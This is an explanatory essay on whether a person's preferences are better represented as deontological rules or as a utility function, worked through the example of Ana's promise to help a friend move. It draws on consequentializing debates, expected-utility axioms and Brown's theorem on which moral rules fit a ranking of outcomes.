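# Deontological rules and utility functions as representations of human preferences

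## What does it mean to represent preferences by rules or by a utility function?

A person has a preference when she would rather have one thing than another. Ethics and decision theory supply two ways of representing a person's preferences. One is a list of rules, such as "keep your promises", that pick out acts to do or avoid. The other is a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes and gives higher numbers to preferred ones. Rules seem the natural form for loyalty to a friend or a partner, and numbers for weighing pay against free time. Most people care about both, so it matters whether one form can replace the other, and with what drawbacks. Moral philosophers have asked whether a ranking of outcomes can reproduce a set of duties. Measurement theorists have asked when one number can be a sum of parts, and computer scientists have asked what resources it takes to write preferences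 down, apply them and learn them from examples.

### Ana's Saturday

Ana has promised to help her friend Ben move house on Saturday. Her partner Dev wants the day with her, and her manager offers her a paid shift. She can do only one of the three. Her preferences might look like this as rules, where the first rule that applies settles the matter:

1. If you have promised someone the day and they have not released you, keep the promise.
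2. If no promise binds you and Dev wants the day, spend it with him.
3. Otherwise, take paid work if there is any.

As numbers on outcomes, they might look like this:

| What Ana does | Ben holds her to the promise | Ben releases her |
|---|---|---|
| Helps Ben move | 5 | 3 |
| Spends the day with Dev | 2 | 6 |
| Works the shift | 1 | 4 |

Under both the rule and the utility function, Ana goes to Ben's house if he holds her to her promise and home to Dev if he releases her. The utility function assigns the day with Dev a 2 if Ben holds her to the promise and a 6 if he releases her, even though the events of the day might be the same. The values can differ because an outcome includes everything that would be the case if Ana did the act, including the act itself and its history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now standardly use "outcome"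 in this broad sense, which allows a kept or broken promise to count as part of the outcome.

The table contains more information than the rules. It ranks a free day with Dev (6) above keeping a promise to Ben (5). That ranking reflects what Ana hopes for, since she cannot choose whether Ben releases her. The rules don't include it, and they also don't rank work against carrying boxes when Ben has released her and Dev is a better choice than either. The numbers in the table need not be sums of points for the promise, for Dev and for the pay.

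### Orderings and numbers

A person's preference ordering over a set of options is how she compares every pair of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds it from one relation, "at least as preferable as". Ana strictly prefers X to Y if she finds X at least as preferable as Y but does not find Y at least as preferable as X. She is indifferent if she finds each at least as preferable as the other. Her ordering is complete if, for any two options X and Y, she finds X at least as preferable as Y, or Y at least as preferable as X, or both. It is transitive if, whenever she finds X at least as preferable as Y and Y at least as preferable as Z, she also finds X at least as preferable as Z.

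A utility function u represents the ordering if u(X) is at least as large as u(Y) exactly when Ana finds X at least as preferable as Y. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive. If the ordering meets both conditions, we can construct u by counting, for each outcome, the outcomes that rank no higher than it, including itself. Because the ordering is transitive, a higher-ranked outcome gets a higher count. The numbers 1 to 6 in Ana's table come from this count.

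A utility function also cannot represent preferences that violate transitivity. Suppose Ana prefers helping Ben move to working a shift, because of her promise; working the shift to spending the day with Dev, because of the money; and spending the day with Dev to helping Ben, because she misses Dev. A utility function would have to give helping Ben a higher number than working, working a higher number than seeing Dev, and seeing Dev a higher number than helping Ben, which is impossible. Philosophers disagree about whether such a cycle is irrational. Larry Temkin has argued that preferences may be cyclic when a different feature is salient in each comparison. John Broome answers that the desirability of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with.

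There is also the money pump argument, in which Ana would pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up where she began, but with less money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out that this argument assumes there is always some sum small enough to be worth paying for the next swap, whatever she has already paid.

People's preferences may also be incomplete. They may be unable to say whether they would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda, and often they don't need to. Someone who knows which of five objects she likes best can choose without ranking the other four. Ana is in that position if Ben holds her to her promise. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires complete preferences. Following Richard Jeffrey, they require only that a person could fill the gaps without contradicting herself. This matters when comparing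 rules with utility functions, because a list of rules can omit comparisons on which Ana has no opinion, whereas a single utility function assigns a number to every outcome and so ranks them all.

### What the numbers mean when outcomes are uncertain

As long as Ana knows what each act will lead to, only the order of the numbers matters, so she could replace 1 to 6 with any six numbers in the same order. This changes when the outcome is uncertain. Take the three outcomes in which Ben holds her to the promise, and suppose that if she puts her name down for the shift, her manager will toss a coin to decide whether she works or is free to help Ben. The order of the outcomes doesn't determine whether this is better than a certain day with Dev. If the utilities are 0 for the shift, 0.1 for Dev and 1 for Ben, the coin toss averages 0.5 and is better than the day with Dev. If the utility for Dev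 is 0.9 instead, the order is the same but the day with Dev is better.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to measure utility using gambles. Their method varies the odds of a gamble between helping Ben move and working the shift until Ana is indifferent between the gamble and the day with Dev. If she is indifferent when the chance of helping Ben is 40 per cent, and we set the utility of the shift at 0 and of Ben's move at 1, the day with Dev has a utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. If we set the shift at 10 and Ben's move at 60 instead, the day with Dev has a utility of 30. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so ratios of utilities have no meaning. Ben's move has two and a half times the utility of the day with Dev on the first scale, but only twice on the second. Ratios of differences are the same on both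 scales. The difference in utility between the shift and the day with Dev is always two-thirds of the difference between the day with Dev and Ben's move.

The method assumes that Ana does not mind the act of gambling with the promise. If she does, the description of the outcomes has to include the gamble. Her numbers also can't be compared with another person's. Dev might answer the same questions about gambles the same way, even though his options range only from bad to quite bad and hers range from a living hell to a dream come true, and the two sets of numbers would not show this difference.

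Why should anyone rank gambles by their average utility in the first place? Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from four conditions, or axioms, on preferences over lotteries, that is, over options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person finds at least one of them as preferable as the other.
- Transitivity: her comparisons chain together without going round in a circle.
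- Continuity: if one outcome is best, one middling and one worst, there are some odds of the best against the worst that she finds exactly as good as the middling one for certain.
- Independence: if she finds one option at least as preferable as another, that ranking survives when she mixes each of them, at the same odds, with the same third option.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities) ranks every lottery as the person does. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

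Real people do not always meet the theorem's conditions. Someone who would not accept any chance, however small, of breaking an absolute rule violates Continuity. Many people violate Independence in a well-known pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In a version with 100 numbered tickets, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble on $2,500, although both options changed in the same way. If the outcomes consist only of money prizes, no utility function has an expected value that fits both choices.

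### Rules, side constraints and aims of one's own

In moral philosophy, a deontological rule requires or forbids a kind of act, and does not depend only on how much good the act brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts deontology with consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of results makes acts right. On the deontological view, each person must obey a norm but does not have the task of maximising how often people obey it.

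Robert Nozick called this idea a "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* sets it out, A may not kill B, even if that is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z. If the rule against killing were a goal of minimising killings, A would have to kill B. As a side constraint, it limits what A may do in pursuit of any goal, including that one. Similarly, if Ana could prevent two colleagues from breaking their own promises by letting Ben down, a goal of minimising broken promises would favour doing so, but her rule would still forbid it.

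Rules like hers are also agent-relative. Derek Parfit introduced the term for theories "giving to different agents, different aims" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*). Under an earlier test from Thomas Nagel, a reason is agent-relative if its full statement refers back to the person who has it, and agent-neutral if it does not. Suppose I have reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. If the reason is that the call would make someone happy, it is agent-neutral, and calling a stranger who would enjoy it as much is equally good. If the reason is that the call would make *my* friend happy, it is agent-relative. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* gives the example of family duties, where I must care for my family and you for yours, so we have distinct aims. Similarly, Ana's aim is to keep her promise to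 Ben. Dev may wish her well, but he does not have that aim because he made no promise.

An agent-relative aim need not be a side constraint. Ana could aim to break as few of her own promises as possible over her lifetime. This aim is agent-relative because it concerns only her own promises, but it would give her a reason to break her promise to Ben this Saturday if that saved her from breaking two promises next month. A side constraint against breaking promises would forbid her from doing so.

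### Preferring, being right, and choosing as if

Much of the literature on rules and rankings is about moral theories, which concern what people ought to do. Ana's preferences can differ from her beliefs about what she ought to do. She may believe that she ought to help Ben and still, all things considered, prefer the day with Dev. An accurate record of her preferences would then put the day with Dev first, despite her moral beliefs. Unlike preferences, moral theories classify acts as obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and they may permit several acts without ranking them.

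Results about moral theories therefore don't automatically apply to preferences. A proof that no ranking can match some theory's verdicts applies to Ana only if her preferences have the same structure as that theory. Some objections to rankings in moral theory are also much weaker when the rankings represent preferences. Mark Schroeder has objected to rankings of what is "better relative to" a person because nobody grasps this notion before doing theory. That is a problem for a moral theory that tries to rely on the ordinary appeal of making things better, but not for a record of Ana's preferences, which are already relative to her.

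A representation can also match someone's choices without describing how she thinks. The forum essay *Deontology for Consequentialists* explains how to turn any theory that is not consequentialist into a "consequentialist doppelganger", by working out what the world would look like if you followed the theory and making that result the goal. The doppelganger approves exactly the same acts as the original, but the essay objects that it leaves out the original's reasons. The essay compares this to a case in which all and only animals with spines have kidneys. One could then identify the animals with kidneys by looking for spines, without error, but having a kidney would still not mean having a spine. Likewise, Ana may go to Ben's house because she promised to, without thinking of a world that contains one more kept promise.

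For some purposes the match is enough. The philosopher Seth Lazar translates his own deontological theory into a ranking of outcomes so that he can apply decision theory to it when information is imperfect, and he calls his interest in the translation purely instrumental. Economists who hold a "revealed preference" view go further and identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. On that view Ana's preferences are automatically complete, since she must do something on Saturday. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The difference matters in practice because nobody has watched Ana in every possible situation, and two representations that fit all her past Saturdays can predict different choices for the next one. Knowing why she kept her word then gives us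 some help in choosing between them.

### Three meanings of "efficient"

Calling one form more efficient than the other may mean that it is shorter to write down. Length depends on the format, and comparing lengths is fair only if both representations express the same preferences. Ana's three rules look shorter than a table of six numbers, but they leave out several comparisons that the table contains.

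It may mean instead that the form takes little information and calculation to act on. "Choose the act with the highest expected utility" is a very short instruction, but to follow it Ana would need the possible outcomes of each act, their probabilities and their utilities. To follow her first rule, she needs to know only whether she has made a promise that still stands. A reader commenting on *Deontology for Consequentialists* suggests that deontology arises because people without the computing power to work out consequences fall back on cached rules that usually work, then come to treat them as axioms. This is a guess about psychology. The rule does save effort, but it can lead to a worse choice, since as written it requires Ana to go and carry boxes even if Dev is in hospital.

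Or it may mean that the form is easy to learn, for someone else or for Ana herself. If Dev sees her go to Ben's, he learns which option she ranks first but not how she ranks the other two. To recover utilities that apply to gambles, he would have to fix two outcomes as the ends of the scale and then find one point of indifference for each of the other four outcomes in the table. Ana can tell him a rule in one sentence, but she may not think of the hospital when she does, and then he won't learn about that exception until a case comes up.

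## How can a duty to a friend or partner be written into a utility function?

Ana's table already includes a kept or broken promise as part of the outcome. In *Structures of normative theories*, James Dreier (1993) gave a general recipe for doing this, which is to count the features of an act that a moral theory treats as relevant among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence.

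It may seem odd to call a broken promise a consequence of breaking it. In 1966 Andrew Oldenquist tried to make sense of such claims by distinguishing acts finely, so that lying is a consequence of speaking in a certain way, and speaking is a consequence of intentions and bodily movements. In *Going Algorithmic*, a study of how far one moral theory can copy another's verdicts, Baumann objects that this changes the meaning of "consequence". Dreier's own answer, in a later paper, is that some consequences are constitutive rather than causal. A badminton player may value practice both for the fitness it produces and as part of what makes her life good. Similarly, letting Ben down is a constitutive consequence of what Ana did.

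### From one price to absolute priority

The recipe doesn't fix how much a broken promise counts. Suppose again that Ana could stop two colleagues from breaking their promises by letting Ben down, say by driving them somewhere on Saturday. Ignoring Dev and the paid shift, let every broken promise lower Ana's utility by 10, whoever breaks it. If she helps Ben, her colleagues break two promises and her utility falls by 20. If she drives them, she breaks one promise and it falls by 10. Letting Ben down therefore gives her higher utility, but her rule forbids it. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 makes no difference, because two broken promises still lower her utility more than one.

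Her utility function must therefore give her own breach a separate weight. If her own breach lowers her utility by 30 and anyone else's lowers it by 10, letting Ben down lowers it by 30 and keeping her promise lowers it by 20, so she goes to Ben's.

This step is more contentious in moral theory than it looks. Baumann explains that a single ranking shared by everyone can't represent the rule. If a common scale gave Ana's breach a weight of 30 and a colleague's a weight of 10, the colleague would have to break two promises of his own to save Ana from breaking one. The rule requires each of them to keep their own promises, so each needs a scale on which their own breaches weigh more. Amartya Sen defended rankings of this kind in the early 1980s, under which the value of an outcome depends on who is evaluating it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialising,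 the usual justification is that people have a special responsibility for their own promises that they don't have for other people's. A utility function that only records Ana's preferences doesn't need this justification, because it is already relative to her.

The two weights also show how far her loyalty goes. She would keep her promise to Ben even if this allowed two breaches by other people, would be indifferent at three, and would break it to prevent four.

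*Consequentializing Constraints* describes one way of understanding a commonsense duty to keep promises as a required aim, in which each person must aim to minimise her own promise-breakings and give this priority over minimising everyone's. Under this aim, Ana should still let Ben down this Saturday if doing so avoids breaking two promises of her own next month. If each broken promise lowers her utility by 30, she loses 30 by letting him down and 60 by going to his house. Her rule forbids letting him down even in this case.

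Hurley's *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* reports Jennie Louise's remedy, which is to make the ranking relative to the time of choice as well as to the person. A breach that Ana commits now could lower her utility by 70, while her breaches at other times still lower it by 30 each. Keeping her word to Ben then lowers her utility by 60 and breaking it lowers it by 70, so she keeps it.

As a side effect, Ana will later wish that she had let Ben down, although on Saturday she preferred not to. When the first of next month's promises falls due, breaking it will be a present breach, with a disutility of 70. The other breach adds 30, for a total of 100. If she had let Ben down instead, the total would be 30, for a single past breach. No single utility function fits her preferences on both dates. The formula that generates the functions is short because "me" and "now" change their reference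 each time she uses it. It assigns a disutility of 70 to a breach by me now, 30 to a breach by me at any other time, and 10 to a breach by anyone else.

Even 70 is not enough if Ana would break three promises next month, since those cost 90. Raising the price to 100 deals with three, but four cost 120. In general, if a present breach costs W and a later one costs w, Ana lets Ben down whenever the number of later breaches she would prevent is greater than W divided by w. However large W is, some number exceeds that ratio. A rule that holds against any number of later breaches would need an infinite W, and writers on the subject accept this for absolute prohibitions. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, gives the example of a ban on lying, under which each person assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. (This is S. Andrew Schroeder, not the Mark Schroeder who objected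 to "better relative to".)

If breaking any promise has a utility of minus infinity, the utility function can't rank one breach above two. Suppose Ana has promised the same Saturday to both Ben and Dev. She must break one promise and would much rather break one than both, but both outcomes have a utility of minus infinity. Martin Peterson has argued for using hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinite quantities of different sizes, so that two breaches can be worse than one. Lexical priority gets the same result more simply. It compares outcomes first by how many promises Ana breaks now, and considers later breaches and other people's breaches only if there is a tie.

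An ordinary utility function can still reproduce this ordering in some circumstances. If each later breach carries a penalty of 30 and Ana could never prevent more than 1,000 of them, any penalty above 30,000 for a present breach is enough. Alternatively, the penalty could halve with each later breach, from 30 for the first to 15 for the second, 7.5 for the third and so on. The total never reaches 60, so a penalty of 70 for a present breach outweighs any number of later ones. But the tenth later breach then carries a penalty of about 0.06, although Ana may think it as bad as the first. No finite penalty for a present breach can outweigh every number of later breaches if each later one carries the same penalty. Absolute priority also affects Ana's choices when an act only risks breaking a promise.

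Ana may not want her promise to Ben to have absolute priority anyway. Schroeder says most deontologists think that killing can be permissible to avert a catastrophe. Frances Kamm writes such limits into the rule, so that someone who would allow a killing to save 50 lives accepts an absolute ban on killing to save fewer than 50. Ana's penalties of 70 and 30 likewise match the rule "keep your promise today unless breaking it would prevent three or more later breaches of your own". The match fails when different considerations occur together. Suppose letting Ben down would prevent one later breach by Ana and five by her colleagues. The penalties for those breaches total 80, against 70 for letting Ben down, so she lets him down, although the rule as written requires her to keep her word. To match the penalties, the rule would need a further exception for every such mixture.

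### What is owed to a friend

For duties to friends and partners, the penalty for a breach depends on whom the duty is owed to, as well as on who commits the breach and when. Ana's utility function might subtract 100 for breaking a promise to Dev today, 70 for breaking one to Ben and 40 for breaking one to a colleague. If she has double-booked herself, she then keeps a promise to Dev over one to Ben, and a promise to Ben over one to the colleague.

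Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, argues that a friend's happiness, knowledge and virtue have more value from my point of view than a stranger's. He traces the extra value to a shared history of doing good, to each other or to outsiders, and perhaps of suffering together. It can't come from the friendship itself, since that is what the account is supposed to explain. Two people who had only read about each other in a newspaper could care intensely about each other without being friends. In a utility function, the weight on Ben would then depend on facts about the past.

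Hurka extends the idea to prohibitions, so that lying to someone close is worse than lying to a stranger. He also offers an alternative in which the two lies are equally wrong but people are more averse to lying to friends. Moral theorists have to choose between these accounts, but either could explain the same preferences in Ana.

A relationship can therefore affect her utility function in two places, as a weight on how well Ben's life goes and as a penalty for betraying his trust. The two can favor opposite choices. Suppose a lie would spare Ben 10 units of distress, and Ana gives his distress three times the weight of a stranger's. The lie is then worth 30 to her. She tells it if the penalty for lying to a friend is 20, but not if it is 40. Without the penalty, she would be more willing to deceive a friend for his own good the closer they were.

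T. M. Scanlon used friendship to attack the idea that valuing something means trying to bring about more of it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which Hurka quotes, he says that someone who values friendship will see reasons "first and foremost" to be a good friend, by being loyal, caring about her friends' interests and staying in touch. A man who betrayed a friend to make several new ones, or so that other people could have more friends, would not be showing how much he valued friendship. If Ana's utility function added 20 points for each friendship, she would gain 40 by betraying Ben for three new friends.

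Hurka replies that Scanlon's example refutes only a crude view that counts friendships. He thinks friendship consists mainly in caring about the good and bad things in a friend's life, and that caring about a thing is always worth less than the thing itself, by a constant fraction such as a quarter. Suppose Ana's betrayal would deprive Ben of some happiness. That happiness would count for 10 if he were a stranger, but it counts for 40 from her point of view because of their history. Her caring about it is worth a quarter of that, or 10. She has no history with a possible new friend, so the same happiness in that friend's life counts for 10, and caring just as much about it is worth 2.5. Betrayal therefore loses her 50 and each new friendship adds 2.5, so she would need more than twenty of them to outweigh the loss. Friendships between other people count for even less, because Hurka thinks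 that a person's own attitudes have more value from her point of view than similar attitudes in others.

Hurka accepts that this priority has limits. People sometimes leave an unsatisfying relationship in the hope of a better one, and this can be reasonable if the expected improvement is large enough. If Ana would not betray Ben for any number of new friends, weights are not enough to represent her preferences, and her utility function needs lexical priority here too.

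Hurka's reply also depends on a concession by Scanlon, who lets the view he is attacking include prohibitions that don't derive from the value of anything. Hurka can therefore say that a prohibition rules out lying to a friend, and that being especially averse to such lies is good. A utility function can represent a prohibition only through its ranking of outcomes, so Ana's refusal to deceive Ben has to appear as a penalty or a priority, as her promise did. The reply succeeds against Scanlon's example, but it doesn't fully translate loyalty into numbers. Loyalty may also require acting from the right motive, which Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, thinks the translation cannot capture.

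### Is the translation a gimmick?

Robert Nozick suspected in 1974 that rankings of this kind are a gimmick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mechanical way to produce them, called the "Footian Procedure" after Philippa Foot. For each choice, the procedure ranks the outcome of every act that a moral theory permits above the outcome of every available act that it forbids. When this can be done consistently, the ranking agrees with the theory by construction, so the agreement is not evidence that anyone has the preferences the ranking represents.

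How much this matters depends on why someone wants the translation. Douglas Portmore wants a better moral theory. He finds it compelling that what we ought to do depends on which outcomes we ought to prefer, and he hopes to keep that idea without accepting utilitarianism's worst conclusions, such as that we may kill an innocent person for a slight gain in total pleasure. His *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* claims that restrictions on promise-breaking and the like fit more plausibly into a ranking of outcomes than into a system of side constraints. The encyclopedia calls his motive earnest, and a translation that was only a gimmick would not serve it.

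Dreier's motive is "notational". He thinks a moral theory and its translation are the same view in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. On this view, neither the theory nor its translation is more of a gimmick than the other. Seth Lazar's motive is pragmatic, since he translates his theory only to apply decision theory to it. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele are also pragmatic, and admit that their models misrepresent or obscure a deontologist's justifications.

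Writing down Ana's preferences is also a pragmatic project. It needs a ranking that fits her choices, and Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* that some moral views have no matching ranking. But if the aim is to record what she prefers rather than what she does, the charge of gimmickry has some force, because the numbers then have to describe her actual preferences.

One way to check whether a utility function describes Ana's preferences, and not only her choices, is to ask about outcomes she doesn't get to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and a parent's child is in the smaller group. Perhaps Sergio ought to save the larger group, but the parent ought to prefer that he save the smaller one. So a preference about an outcome can be more than a restatement of somebody's duty. Suppose Ana learns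 that last year either she let a friend down or two of her colleagues each let one down, and she can't remember which. If she hopes it was the colleagues, penalties of 30 for her own breach and 10 for each of theirs describe something about her besides her choices. If she hopes it was her, because then fewer people were let down, the penalties predict her conduct but not her preferences. A defender of the utility function could reply that Ana minds deliberately breaking a promise to prevent other breaches, and assign the 30 to that feature alone. This might be right, but it is a different claim about Ana, and she could tell us if it were false.

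Portmore adjusts judgements about which outcomes people ought to prefer and judgements about how they ought to act until the two fit together, rather than using the mechanical procedure. This can mean rejecting a verdict of the original theory. If I judge that I ought to turn my daughter in to the police but also that I ought to prefer that I don't, I have to give up one of these judgements. A record of Ana's preferences can leave such a conflict unresolved.

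### Does it matter why she keeps her word?

Another objection is that the translation gets the explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt, in 1928, and W. D. Ross, in 1939, argued that a broken promise is bad, if it is bad at all, only because breaking promises is wrong. Hurley adds that if we first work out which acts are forbidden and then rank the outcomes to match, the ranking is an "explanatory fifth wheel". Christopher Howard gives a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that the reason not to kill is the value of the person you would be killing, whereas under the ranking it is a self-indulgent preference for keeping your own hands clean.

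The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a reason can depend on a preference without originating in it. The victim's value may give you a duty to respect her, which may give you reason to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill her. That preference may in turn explain why killing her is wrong. Howard's argument doesn't rule out this explanation, though it remains open whether the preference adds anything to it.

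A utility function for Ana must attach the 70 to some feature of the outcome. It doesn't have to settle what makes promise-breaking wrong, but her reasons for keeping promises help determine which feature to use. Suppose Ben has hired a removal firm and forgotten to tell her. If the 70 attaches to breaking her promise, she loses it by staying at home. If it attaches to letting down someone who is counting on her, she loses nothing. Both functions fit every Saturday on which her friends did need her. Someone who knows whether she cares about her record of keeping promises or about Ben can predict what she will do if she hears about the firm and can't reach him.

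### What a single number hides

Schroeder accepts for the sake of argument that the translation is always possible, and asks what anyone gains by it. He argues that Portmore's and Dreier's reasons for translating are incompatible. Dreier holds that calling an outcome good says little more than that it is the one to choose. If so, "you may always bring about the best outcome" is true by definition, and can't be what attracts people to consequentialism. Portmore also needs the translated theory to be more attractive than the original, which is impossible if they are the same theory. We can write down Ana's preferences without settling this dispute.

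Schroeder's criticisms of pragmatic translation apply more directly to Ana. Some acts are wrong but have better results than the permitted alternatives. His examples include a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes and a lawyer who tricks a dying billionaire into leaving her fortune to a good cause. If the benefit falls just short of justifying the deception, a single ranking places these acts just below the least good permissible act, next to acts such as giving slightly too little to charity. But deceiving someone seems quite different from giving too little, and the two may call for different responses from the people affected.

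The same thing can happen to Ana. If she lets Ben down (−70) to do something for a stranger (+69), the total value to her is −1. If she helps Ben but forgets to bring the packing tape (−1), the total is also −1. She may be indifferent between these outcomes, yet feel that only the first calls for an apology she would find hard to make. A formula that keeps −70 and +69 as separate entries preserves this difference, which is lost if only the totals are recorded. Schroeder discusses the logician Paul McNamara, who merges several moral orderings into one. McNamara has mentioned that it may sometimes help to go back to the unmerged orderings but, as far as Schroeder can tell, never does so in his published work.

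Another problem is that people tend to accept whatever the format makes easy. Health economists often compare treatments by adding up the healthy years that each one gains. They know how to account for who gets those years, and many think it matters. But in a 1996 article on one such measure, the disability-adjusted life year, Christopher Murray treated the plain total as the default and left distribution out because the evidence was conflicting. Schroeder thinks this has probably made real decisions less sensitive to distribution than the public and most health policy-makers would want. In Ana's case, the easiest function to write down misrepresents her preferences because it applies the same penalty of 10 to every broken promise.

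### From numbers back to rules

Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, points out that translation also works in the other direction. Any set of verdicts, including those of a consequentialist theory, can be written as a list with one instruction for each verdict. If the theory forbids killing Jones, the list includes "DON'T kill Jones". Sachs calls consequentialising a double-edged sword because a list of this kind can usually match whatever consequentialising does for the appeal of consequentialism. Hurley proposes a more orderly version that ranks acts directly by the reasons for and against them, without ranking outcomes.

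A list with one entry per case doesn't look much like a set of principles, and Shelly Kagan has compared it to a shopping list. Baumann considers ways to shorten it. One is to merge entries wherever the verdict is always the same. This works for "don't torture for the sake of torture" but not for lying, since most consequentialist theories sometimes require a lie. Another is to borrow Ross's idea of duties that hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. This shortens the list, but someone still has to decide which duty is weightier in each case, so the comparisons that the numbers used to record must now be made between duties.

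Ana's original table is small enough to translate completely. Whether or not Ben holds her to her promise, she might have all three options or any two of them, so there are eight possible choices and eight instructions. They reduce to two:

- If Ben holds you to the promise, help him if you can; failing that, spend the day with Dev; failing that, work.
- If Ben releases you, spend the day with Dev if you can; failing that, work; failing that, help Ben.

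The two instructions agree with the six numbers in every choice she could face between certain outcomes. Like her original rules, they leave out how a free day with Dev compares with a kept promise to Ben. If the six numbers had come from gambles, the instructions would also leave out the odds at which she would risk one outcome for another. Someone trying to recover her table from the instructions would then have to ask her for both the comparison and the odds.

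## Which rules cannot be written as a ranking of outcomes?

Ana's two instructions match a ranking because they put her options in the same order whichever ones she has. Some rules change the order depending on which options are available, so they don't match one. Brown worked out exactly which sets of moral verdicts match a ranking of outcomes.

In his model, a person chooses from a menu, a finite set of possible worlds. Each world is a complete way things might be, and is the outcome of one available act. A "rightness function" represents a moral theory by picking, for each person and each menu, the options that the theory permits. It may pick several options or none. The function maximises a ranking if it picks exactly the top-ranked options on every menu. The ranking must be complete and transitive, but it can contain ties.

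Brown calls a theory consequentialist if its rightness function maximises exactly one ranking. He proves that this is so if and only if the function meets three conditions:

- Agent Neutrality: if two people face the same menu, the function permits them the same options.
- No Moral Dilemmas: the function permits at least one option on every menu.
- Dominance: if the function permits X but not Y on one menu, it does not permit Y on any other menu that contains X.

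A ranking guarantees all three. Everyone uses the same ranking, and a finite menu always has at least one top-ranked option. If X is at the top of a menu and Y is not, then X ranks above Y, so Y can't be at the top of any menu that includes X.

To prove the converse, Brown builds a ranking for each person from menus with two options. Y ranks at least as high as X if the function permits Y when X and Y are the only options. This ranking is complete because the function must permit at least one option from every pair.

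The ranking is also transitive. Suppose Y ranks at least as high as X, and Z at least as high as Y, but Z does not rank at least as high as X. Then the function permits only X from the pair X and Z, so Dominance forbids Z when all three are available. The function can't permit Y from the three either, because Dominance would then forbid Z in the pair Y and Z, where the function permits it. Nor can it permit X, because Dominance would then forbid Y in the pair X and Y, where the function permits it. No permitted option remains, which No Moral Dilemmas rules out.

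The last step is to check that the function also picks the top of this ranking on larger menus. If it permits X on a larger menu, no other option there beats X when only the two are available, because if one did, Dominance would forbid X on the larger menu. If it doesn't permit X, it permits some other option Y, and by Dominance Y beats X in a pair. No other ranking fits, because two different rankings disagree about some pair, and what the function permits from that pair can match only one of them.

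### One person at a time

The proof uses Agent Neutrality only to extend one person's ranking to everybody else, which isn't necessary for recording Ana's preferences. If we read "permits" as "Ana is willing to choose", the other two conditions guarantee a ranking that fits her choices.

Agent Neutrality becomes relevant again if a person's preferences depend on the date. Suppose she won't break a promise on Saturday even to prevent herself from breaking two next month. She then ranks the same two worlds differently on Saturday than she does next month, just as two people with different aims might, so each date needs its own ranking.

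### Settling for good enough

Dominance excludes some ordinary rules, such as satisficing, which accepts any option that is good enough, even if a better one is available. Brown's example is a made-up theory that permits an option if its total well-being is at least 80 per cent of the total in every alternative.

| Well-being of the options | 80 per cent of the best | Permitted options |
|---|---|---|
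| 80, 100, 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 |
| 60, 80, 100 | 80 | 80 and 100 |

When Ana buys Ben a birthday present, the presents she is willing to give him might depend on what else the shop has. If the best present there is worth 120, she would give him one worth 100 but refuse to give him one worth 80. If the best is worth 100, she would happily give him either that one or the one worth 80. No ranking of the presents fits her rule, because it would have to put 100 above 80 to fit the first case and tie them to fit the second.

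Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, points out that satisficing rules need value on a ratio scale, which has a real zero. If we add 100 to every number on the first menu, the options go from 80, 100 and 120 to 180, 200 and 220. Eighty per cent of the best is now 176, so all three pass, including the one that failed before. The utilities derived from Ana's choices between gambles have an arbitrary zero, so "within 80 per cent of the best" has no meaning for them. She would have to state her rule in a unit with a real zero, such as money or hours.

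A rule with a fixed standard is easier to write as a ranking. Suppose Ana accepts anything worth at least 80 and, if nothing reaches 80, takes the best available. A ranking that ties everything worth 80 or more and orders the rest by value reproduces her rule exactly. But it implies that she is indifferent between 80 and 120, when she may well prefer 120 and be content with 80.

### Permission to do less than the best

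Many people think morality often leaves us a choice between helping others and looking after ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with two painkillers. Suppose Ana has built up a tolerance and needs both to relieve her moderate pain, while two strangers in the same pain need only one each. Giving the painkillers away would relieve twice as much pain, but it seems permissible for her to keep them.

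If she may either keep the tablets or use them to relieve two strangers, a single ranking has to tie the two options. If the tablets could relieve three strangers instead, she may still keep them, so keeping them also ties with relieving three. But if she gives them away, it seems she should relieve three strangers rather than two. Relieving three then ranks above relieving two, although both tie with keeping the tablets, which is impossible in a complete and transitive ranking. Dominance also fails, because when all three options are open she may keep the tablets but may not relieve only two strangers, yet she may relieve two if the only alternative is keeping the tablets.

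Portmore's answer uses two rankings. One counts only other people's utility, and the other counts everyone's but gives the agent's own ten times the weight of anyone else's. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. He calls this view Schefflerian utilitarianism, after the philosopher Samuel Scheffler.

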